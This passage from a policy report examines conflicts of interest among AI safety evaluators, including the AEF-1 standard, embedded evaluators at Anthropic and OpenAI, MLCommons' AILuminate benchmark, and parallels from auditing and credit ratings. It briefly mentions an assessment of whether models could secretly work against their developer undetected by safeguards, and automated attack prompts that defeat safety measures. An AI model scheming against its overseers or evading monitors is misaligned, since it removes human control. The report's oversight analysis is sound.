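An assessor can have ties to the assessed firm beyond access and free computing. Some ties become stronger if the firm also rents out the computers the assessor uses.

| Tie | How it could sway the assessor | If the firm also owns a cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The assessor wants the firm to hire it again | Little change |
| Free computing or model credits | The assessor may be unable to afford its tests without them | Stronger, because cloud credits can pay for nearly all of its work |
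| Future access | The firm can refuse to provide its next model | Stronger, because the firm can also refuse machines |
| Other business | A bad report could cost the assessor a separate contract | Stronger if the assessor sells services for that cloud |
| Investors in common | An investor may gain from a good result | Stronger, because cloud companies own shares in other developers |
| Donors | A donor may own shares in the firm | Little change |
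| Past or prospective jobs | Staff may feel loyal to a former employer or hope for an offer | Little change |
| Personal relations | Staff may not want to hurt a friend or partner | No change |

Free computing is the tie between assessor and firm that changes most when the firm owns the cloud. Credits from a company that only makes models normally cover the use of those models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR uses what it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so this support already goes beyond assessing the company that gave it. Cloud credits could also cover an assessor's data storage, its scoring software and its tests of other companies' models, so an assessor that lost them might have to stop all its assessments.

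How much this matters depends on the test. The Gemini pilot needed one GPU, and renting one for a short test probably costs much less than paying people to read the answers. Tests in which AI agents work for hours need far more computing, which a small non-profit might struggle to pay for.

An assessor that has a dispute with one cloud provider can move to another. OpenMined ran its 2024 rehearsal on Microsoft's Azure and its 2026 pilot on Google Cloud, so its software does not seem to depend on either. But the three largest cloud providers all develop AI models, so an assessor that uses one of their clouds and tests every leading developer is renting from a company it assesses.

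Some assessors have personal ties to AI companies that have little to do with who owns the data centre. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre it shares with AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do evaluations, so banning all such ties might leave almost nobody to do the work.

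### What does AEF-1 require?

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, wrote AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist that assessors can publish alongside their results. Under AEF-1, the assessed firm must not have organisational or financial control over the assessor. For many other ties, the standard requires only disclosure. For instance, an assessor has to say whether a competitor of the assessed firm owns part of the assessor, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the firm or a direct competitor.

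AEF-1 does not ban assessors from taking payment from the companies they assess. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the result. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. The developer can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but cannot redact a result for being unfavourable.

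These rules let readers judge how much weight a result deserves. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, which readers can compare with the 20 days in the AEF-1 standard, but AEF-1 gave SecureBio no way to obtain the other 16. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power.

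SecureBio's account of the standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis and redaction, but not who owns the test machines. The closest rule prohibits organisational or financial control. A company might arguably have such control if it owned the only computers an assessor could use, but few people would say that an ordinary cloud contract gives it that control. An assessor could probably follow these practices fully while testing Gemini on Google's computers with Google's verifier.

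The AI Evaluator Forum has set stricter terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says the evaluator's organisation should not be owned or governed by leading AI companies or have other significant commercial business with them. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, with funding that continues even if the findings embarrass the company. More than 100 people signed it, including Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI.

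Read literally, "significant commercial business" could include a large cloud contract. An assessor that spent most of its budget on Google Cloud would then be unsuitable to work inside Google. The letter does not define the term, and the signatories may have meant only money the company pays the assessor.

### Do the Forum's own members pass?

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members are too close to the industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three. He borrows a test from METR's own policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil or tobacco companies.

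His examples vary in strength. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, which is a real tie. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, but this links two evaluation organisations rather than an evaluator and a company it assesses. Former employees can also become critics, as Kokotajlo did.

The donors' effect is harder to judge. A donor with shares in an AI company could lose money if an assessor found something alarming. But people who give to AI safety organisations presumably want them to find problems, and money from the assessed firm would seem to create a more direct conflict. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund.

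After the first post, people involved with the Forum pointed its author to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then went through the standard looking for loopholes. He observes that the checklist asks about jobs people hold during the evaluation, but not about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives three examples:

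- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI, which lists him as a contributor to its own safety report on that model.
- METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits someone who had recently left OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention this.

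In the first case, METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have revealed them even though no specific question required it. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers all three cases, but the assessor decides what is relevant. If Bak-Coleman is right about the third case, METR applied this requirement inconsistently, and a direct question about recent employers would have prevented that.

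Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an assessor. His example is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. He acknowledges that this shows investment, not control. AEF-1 would also require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The conflict of interest is unusual because a competitor that owned part of OpenAI's assessor would gain from a harsh report. The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators partly addresses his objection by ruling out ownership by any leading AI company, but it may not cover a small stake.

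His most serious objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure that future access creates. METR's experience supports him. METR disclosed this pressure in detail, but the pressure still affected which redactions METR challenged and which claims it published. The second post appeared on 3 December 2026, so the Forum has had little time to answer it.

### Moving into the company's offices

Embedded assessors see far more than outsiders, but they also depend more on the company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, so it could lose sales if its own evaluators found serious faults in Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict. Accenture would probably not qualify under the Forum's letter, published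 the same month.

Anthropic later gave its closest access to METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly.
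3. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

Six METR employees are in the third tier, with company hardware and office space, while SecureBio is in the first. SecureBio has good principles, which do not let a developer hide an unfavourable result. But it has accepted terms that require Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic can withhold a whole report. These terms may not formally contradict the principles, because SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report and not testing a model.

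Close access has not prevented METR from publishing significant findings. In November, after about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV notes that Anthropic's chief executive had meanwhile called for the industry to slow down, which made the finding awkward for the company. But investors may have welcomed it, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR also reported that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could present its estimates. Anthropic treats this project as separate from its embedded programme.

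OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe what each assessor will do. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI decides which employees the team may speak to freely |
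| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire looks the least like an independent assessor. thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down, which suggests it values its independence. But the possibility of another offer gives it much the same incentive as an evaluator hoping for a job.

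Apollo has negotiated better terms for publication. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

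Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She adds that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots.

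OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. But it recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. Whether or not it had good reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

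Embedding an assessor inside Google could in principle fill some of the gaps in the Gemini pilot. The assessor might be able to read the code that AVERI had to take on trust and examine the data centre's records. The AI Evaluator Forum welcomes calls for embedded evaluation, including posts by the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But even METR cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, and Google might withhold details of its secret operations for the same reason. An embedded assessor would also depend on Google for its office and access to staff, as well as for the model and the machines.

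### Who had ties to whom in the Gemini pilot?

Of the technical report's 30 authors, 23 are affiliated with Google, the assessed firm, or OpenMined, which supplied the software. Fifteen list Google, including the first author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined, and eight list only OpenMined. Of the other seven, four are from AVERI, two from MLCommons and one from Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

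Trask, the report's first author, is affiliated with both the company under assessment and OpenMined, whose software, PySyft, AVERI used to review Google's code. The report discloses this, and it is normal for the people who develop a method to write the first paper about it. But readers should treat the report as the developers' account of their own work, not as an outside review.

OpenMined also has older connections to Google. In its announcement, OpenMined thanks Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta for early funding and support of PySyft, without saying how much each contributed or when. More recently, it has relied on a multi-year commitment from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, so it probably depends less on those companies than it once did. It still needs their cooperation, because PySyft can protect a closed model only if a developer supplies one.

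The assessor has personal connections to both OpenMined and Google. OpenMined thanks Brundage, the head of AVERI, for helping to guide PySyft over the years. It also thanks William Isaac, the technical report's last author and one of the Google employees who announced the pilot. AVERI staff were therefore judging answers in a project whose software was supported by both their own director and a senior figure at the assessed firm. This is not improper, and people who have worked together may find it easier to try something new. But AVERI's director had a reason to want the method to succeed, whatever the test showed about Gemini.

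The technical report lists affiliations but has no other statement of funding or conflicts of interest, so readers cannot learn from it who funds AVERI. Because AVERI wrote the report jointly with Google, it could not have had full editorial control. Three weeks after Google announced the pilot, Brundage signed the Forum's letter asking that embedded evaluators have such control and disclose potential conflicts. AVERI was not embedded at Google, so the letter would not strictly have applied.

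Trask and colleagues published no scores, so these ties cannot have made Gemini look safer in print. They may have influenced the decision to omit the scores or the report's confident description of the method, but no public evidence shows that they did. Singapore's institute has the fewest visible ties to Google or OpenMined, but the public also knows the least about its test. OpenMined directs readers to separate accounts by Google DeepMind, AVERI and MLCommons, but to none by the institute.

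## What happens when the assessed firm helps to write the standard?

Even an assessor with no ties to Google would need a definition of a dangerous answer. AILuminate's definitions come from MLCommons working groups in which Google takes part. A company that helps to write a standard can affect a result before anyone runs a test, because the standard determines which harms count, how many failures are acceptable, what evidence an assessor may rely on and how the result appears in public.

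### Which harms count?

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the first full version of the benchmark, which has twelve hazard categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass harm |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
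| Contextual (harmful only in some products) | Specialised advice, sexual content |

In six of the twelve categories, including non-violent crimes, a chatbot may give information about a harmful act but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Fraud, the bank's concern, falls under non-violent crimes, along with theft, drug offences, illegal gun-making and hacking. The official test has 1,000 prompts per category. If the prompts cover the six kinds of non-violent crime the standard lists evenly, only about 170 would concern financial crime of any sort. The bank would therefore learn fairly little about fraud from a good grade in this category.

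Some of the definitions are convenient for developers. A chatbot that gives bad financial or medical advice passes if it adds a disclaimer, because the people who label answers must ignore whether the advice is accurate. This rule has a practical reason, since checking accuracy would take experts in every field. And a group that only wanted an easy test would hardly have included defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which can expose developers to lawsuits.

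The benchmark also leaves out some harder problems, such as bias, long conversations and expert attackers. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, PRISM Eval refined its prompts automatically and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal use, but every model tested became less safe under deliberate attack. MLCommons has since drafted a separate test of such attacks. The draft concentrates on open-weight models and does not name the models, so the bank can't use it to see how Gemini performs.

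### How does a violation rate become a grade?

MLCommons chose three outside suppliers from more than 25 candidates to write the prompts. It drew the practice prompts and the hidden official prompts at random from the same pool, so the two sets should be about equally hard.

Several AI models judge the answers together. MLCommons trained some of them on answers that people had labelled, with three people voting on each. The models miss few dangerous answers but wrongly flag many safe ones.

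The grade depends mainly on a ratio:

R = violation rate of the tested system / violation rate of the reference system

MLCommons takes the two safest models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A system earns "Very Good" if R is at most 0.5, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, "Fair" from 1.5 up to 3, and "Poor" from 3 upwards. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is a violation rate of 0.1% or less.

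Suppose that the bank's chatbot breaks the rules on 4% of prompts. Its grade would depend on how well other companies' small models did:

| Reference system's violation rate | R | Chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.5 | Very Good |
| 4% | 1 | Good |
| 2% | 2 | Fair |
| 1% | 4 | Poor |

A relative scale has the advantage of becoming stricter as the technology improves. Some of the judges' errors also cancel out, because they are too strict with the reference system too. But the bank can't use the scale to decide whether 4% is safe enough. MLCommons describes "Good" in one place as a competitive level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level, but if the whole industry were careless, a system could be competitive without being acceptable. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the margin of error around a result can span more than one grade.

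The companies also had some influence over the first set of results. MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest, and offered to include its sponsors. It worked with the companies to pick one advanced model and one cheaper model from each.

MLCommons also does not allow anyone to compare AILuminate results with those of a different benchmark. This prevents misleading comparisons between incompatible scores, but the rule, read literally, would also stop a critic from pointing out that a model graded "Very Good" had done badly on a harder test.

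### Who pays for MLCommons, and who votes?

MLCommons is a non-profit of the kind that US tax law calls a business league, a category that also covers trade associations. It grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI hardware and, according to MLCommons' *Our Members*, has more than 125 members. MLCommons' *Get Involved* gives the dues that applied until June 2025, when MLCommons planned to raise them:

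| Type of member | Yearly dues | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Yes |
| Academic | Free | Yes |
| Non-profit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | No |
| Non-profit or government body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | No |

Paying members also owed a joining fee equal to one year's dues. A consumer group with 20 employees would have paid as much as an AI start-up of the same size, but only the start-up could have voted.

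MLCommons' *Leadership* has an undated list of ten board members. Eight work for companies: Google, Alibaba Cloud, Meta, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Graphcore and Myrtle.ai. One is a Harvard professor and one works for MLCommons. Nobody on the list represents a consumer group or a customer such as the bank.

The votes probably matter less for AILuminate than for MLCommons' own affairs. Anyone can join the AILuminate working group without becoming a member, and the group made its design decisions by consensus. The consumer group could therefore argue for a stricter definition of fraud without paying. But it would have to find someone to attend weekly meetings and do the work between them, which is easier for a company that pays engineers to take part.

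Sponsors pay for much of this work. In *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, MLCommons thanks them and states that the safety benchmarks would not be possible without them.

### What has Google contributed?

Google has helped with the safety benchmark since the beginning. The announcement *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC* lists the first participants as three academics and ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2023, Sinha and Croak announced in *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* that Google would fund the testing platform and provide technical expertise and several datasets. They thanked the Google employees involved, including William Isaac and Madeleine Elish, who both later co-wrote the technical report on the Gemini pilot.

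Google's most important link to MLCommons is Peter Mattson, a senior staff engineer at the company. He co-founded MLCommons, is its president and sits on its board. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, he also co-chairs the AILuminate working group with Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology. In a 2025 MLCommons post, Mattson said the organization's mission is to make AI better for everyone, which it interprets as "growing the market in a way that delivers benefits to us all."

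Few of the people who did the detailed work were from Google. The AILuminate paper has roughly 100 authors, five of whom list Google or Google DeepMind as their employer. The others include employees of Meta, Nvidia and Intel, and many academics. But Google's support has continued. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme to give businesses assurance that AI systems are reliable, with backing from Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG.

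These records show that a Google employee leads both the organisation and the group that wrote a test for Google's models, and that Google helped to pay for it. None of them shows that Google weakened a definition or a threshold, but a reader of the finished standard could not tell whether Google had objected to a proposed category.

### What do the safeguards leave open?

MLCommons addresses conflicts of interest by pointing out that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that the process is open, and that several outside companies write the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. This seems too optimistic, because a company that sells a chatbot this year gains from a good grade this year. A definition can also favour a company without anyone cheating.

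The more specific safeguards are stronger:

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers write the prompts, and MLCommons does not share them broadly with working-group members | A member preparing its model for particular prompts | Members still define the hazards |
| The official prompts are hidden | Training on the test | In an ordinary test, the prompts may go to the company's own servers |
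| Several AI models judge the answers, and MLCommons keeps their identity secret | A company tuning its model to please the judges | Outsiders cannot check who made the judges |
| MLCommons does not run official tests on demand | Unlimited attempts | A company can practise on similar prompts with the same judges |
| An advertised system must match the tested one | Adding or removing safety features after the test | Enforcement relies partly on declarations from developers |

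Trask and colleagues rightly emphasise the value of keeping the prompts secret. But they say only that the prompts were "not shared broadly", so some members may have seen them. More importantly, even if Google could not see any of the prompts, it could still have influenced what every prompt was about.

The judges are secret, so the public cannot find out whether a Google model helps to grade Gemini. Ghosh and colleagues chose them from candidates that included safety models from Google, Meta and Nvidia. Using several judges reduces the risk of bias towards one maker's products. The working group built the system of judges, so some of its members presumably know which ones it uses, but MLCommons withholds the judges' training data from everyone, including members.

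The rule about practice is better than it looks, because the official prompts differ from the practice prompts. If a company tries 27 versions on the practice prompts and submits the best one, luck in the choice of practice prompts does not inflate its official score. This avoids much of the problem with Chatbot Arena. The rule does not help if a version did well by exploiting the judges' mistakes, since the same judges mark both tests.

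MLCommons also has few ways to catch a company that trains on the practice prompts. Its licence forbids this, but the paper's checklist records that MLCommons had no signed agreements with developers about it. MLCommons had not planted marked prompts either, which would let an outsider detect the training later.

### Cloud companies in other standards bodies

A standard can also determine which evidence an assessor accepts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association whose members include the large cloud providers, publishes security controls for AI. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. Under the guidelines, auditors should check this by looking at reports and certificates the company already has, such as certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage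 AI. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) states that the Gemini app and Google Cloud have this certification.

Accepting certificates avoids repeated work, and auditors are also supposed to check what a certificate covers. But a certificate for good management is not evidence that a model refuses to help fraudsters. For many of the guidelines, the auditor checks whether the company has tested its model and fixed the problems it found, rather than questioning the model directly.

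In the United States, the standards agency NIST runs an AI consortium whose listed members include Microsoft, Meta and MLCommons. Microsoft can therefore contribute both directly and through MLCommons. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that one of the consortium's six task groups is working on a preliminary draft about how to test and evaluate AI. The consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May and now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption.

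The stakes are higher in Europe, where the committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission formally recognises such a standard, EU law presumes that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. AILuminate has no such legal force. Companies send experts to the committee through national standards bodies, which cast the votes. This prevents a company from buying a vote, but a multinational could still have employees on several national committees.

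### Would it be better to keep the companies out?

Sinha and Croak argue that a safety benchmark can't be good unless companies provide test data, engineers and money. AILuminate, for example, needed 24,000 English prompts, outside suppliers and paid labellers, and few universities could have sustained that work for years. Developers also know how their models fail. They are more likely to use a test they helped to design, and even a perfectly independent benchmark would achieve little if no company would use it.

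They also compare AI safety benchmarks with benchmarks for computer speed, which have helped the hardware industry improve its products. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a customer soon notices if a new computer is slow, but a bank may not discover for years that its chatbot helps fraudsters.

SATA (Serial ATA) is a standard for connecting storage drives to computers. The *Bylaws of Serial ATA International Organization* reserve board seats for Intel, Dell and other named companies for as long as they remain members. This is probably harmless, because those companies lose sales if their products don't work together. If the same companies were writing a safety standard, they could all gain from a lenient threshold, and customers might never notice.

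Formal standards bodies therefore limit any one side's influence. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, has traditionally considered a safety standards committee unbalanced if any one interest group makes up more than a third of its members. ANSI also requires public comment and a way to appeal.

AILuminate is not an ANSI standard, but if it were, developers would have exceeded ANSI's limit, because at least six of the first 13 participants in its working group were companies that made their own language models. The group has since become much larger and more varied. It is also more open than many formal committees, which may charge for a seat. However, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they held no public comment period, and non-profits that pay for membership of MLCommons do not get a vote.

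MLCommons does fairly well on disclosure. The paper names the authors' employers, and the website shows who chairs the group and who sits on the board, so an outsider can learn that a Google engineer leads the work. But a list of employers does not show what each company asked for.

Companies can contribute expertise without controlling the standard. Google could donate datasets and explain how models fail without chairing the group or having a say in the threshold for a "Good" rating. AILuminate's makers already separate some of these roles, since the people who define the hazards mostly do not see the prompts.

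### Google's proposal for an industry-funded regulator

In June 2026, Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) that would have an official role in approving advanced models. According to *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026), industry would fund FARO, a federal agency would supervise it, and both independent and industry representatives would govern it. FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before companies released their most advanced models. It would pay enough to attract specialists who might otherwise work for the companies.

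A federally supervised system with audits before release and better-paid evaluators would have some advantages over the voluntary schemes. Someone outside the industry would have the power to object, the audits would come early enough to matter, and evaluators could be less dependent on future jobs at the companies.

Gondwe accepts that regulators need technical knowledge, but he worries that the regulated companies would provide much of FARO's money and expertise and some of its leaders. He also objects that Google wants FARO to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator told to do this might find it hard to delay a release when the evidence was incomplete. Much would depend on details such as how many board seats industry held, whether a company could reduce its payments after a bad result, and whether the federal agency could overrule the board.

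Gondwe's main criticism is about which harms the plan covers. FARO would deal with the most advanced models and with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For ordinary chatbots and automated decisions, Google would generally rely on existing laws, which already forbid fraud and discrimination and would be updated where necessary. Gondwe argues that these laws work best when there is one clear act and one clear victim, whereas an automated system may disadvantage people gradually through many small decisions. The bank's chatbot would probably fall outside FARO's work unless it used one of the most advanced models, and even then FARO might test whether it helps with weapons but not whether it helps with fraud.

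Google also suggests that other countries could accept FARO's approval without repeating the whole evaluation. This would help governments that have few specialists, but they would also adopt FARO's view of which harms matter. A country that relied entirely on FARO would give up local tests like the one Singapore's institute ran in the Gemini pilot.

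## What have other industries learned about assessors who depend on the firms they assess?

Nobody seems to have measured how much an AI assessor's results change when the assessor depends on the developer. Researchers have measured this effect among pollution auditors in India, in a controlled experiment. The evidence from other industries is less rigorous, but some of it concerns problems closer to those in AI, such as an assessed firm that knows more than its assessor, or a product that behaves better during a test.

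### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

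The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The research team assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
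4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories audited under the old system. The auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of factories as over the limit for boiler dust, while the re-checks found 59% over. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor who makes up a number has a reason to choose one that passes without looking suspiciously good.

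The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories in the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty factories in the control group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

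Because each factory in the new system got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise when that pay began. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, for example, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some re-checks. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip the work.

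The direction of this result probably applies to AI better than its size does. Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market that everyone involved considered unreliable, whereas METR takes no fees from AI companies and has written at length about its own conflicts of interest. Re-checking was also easier in Gujarat, because a second team could take a sample from the same pipe. A second AI assessor would need the developer's permission to test a closed model, and might judge the same answers differently.

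The effect on emissions seems the least likely to carry over to AI assessments. Factories had reason to fear an accurate report, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. A developer that does badly in a voluntary assessment faces no such penalty.

### Who pays for a credit rating?

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors use the ratings, but the agencies get most of their revenue from the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt. An issuer with many future deals that need ratings is a valuable customer.

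Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, found that agencies rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans more favourably when the issuer brought them more business. They controlled for the issuer and for many measures of risk. The effect was larger for very complex deals and for deals from the credit boom before the financial crisis. This is discouraging for AI, because complexity makes a generous judgement harder to detect, and judging a language model's safety is at least as complex as judging a bundle of mortgages.

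Part of this pattern could have an innocent explanation, since an issuer might give more business to an agency that sincerely thinks well of it. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* helps to rule this out by examining defaults in India, where rating agencies also sold other services to some of the issuers they rated. They gave these issuers higher ratings than other agencies did, yet the issuers were more likely to default. Both effects grew with the amount the issuer paid. If the agencies had simply known their customers better, those customers should have defaulted less often than other agencies' ratings implied.

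Duflo and colleagues mention two further studies from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. At an AI assessor, staff who deal with the client might similarly reach different results from staff who don't.

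Having the users of a rating pay for it may also create a conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from the company's own investors can counteract this. An investor who already owns a bond may not want to hear that it is risky. Similarly, a bank that has built its customer service around a chatbot might prefer an assessor that finds nothing wrong with it.

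Credit ratings are easier to study than AI assessments because borrowers either repay or default, and anyone can eventually compare the ratings with those outcomes. AI assessments have no equally clear outcome to check against, so a lenient assessor could keep its reputation for much longer.

### Auditors' other business after Enron

The US energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services, and many people suspected that this business made the auditor more lenient.

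Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Duflo and colleagues, the act limits the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It also put auditors under a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this. The EU later required it for banks, insurers and listed companies. According to a study from ECMI, a European research institute on capital markets, the EU's reform also banned some non-audit services and capped the fees for others.

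None of these rules changed who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Limits of this kind would help with a firm like Accenture, which assesses Anthropic and promotes its products. They would do little to reduce the dependence of a small non-profit that sells nothing to the developer but needs access to its next model. A limit on what an assessor sells to a cloud company also would not cover what the company gives the assessor, such as free computing.

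### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that a new aircraft is safe. It does not have enough specialists to examine every part of every design, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing, for example, paid the employees who did this work on its aircraft, and it also wanted those aircraft certified.

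The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

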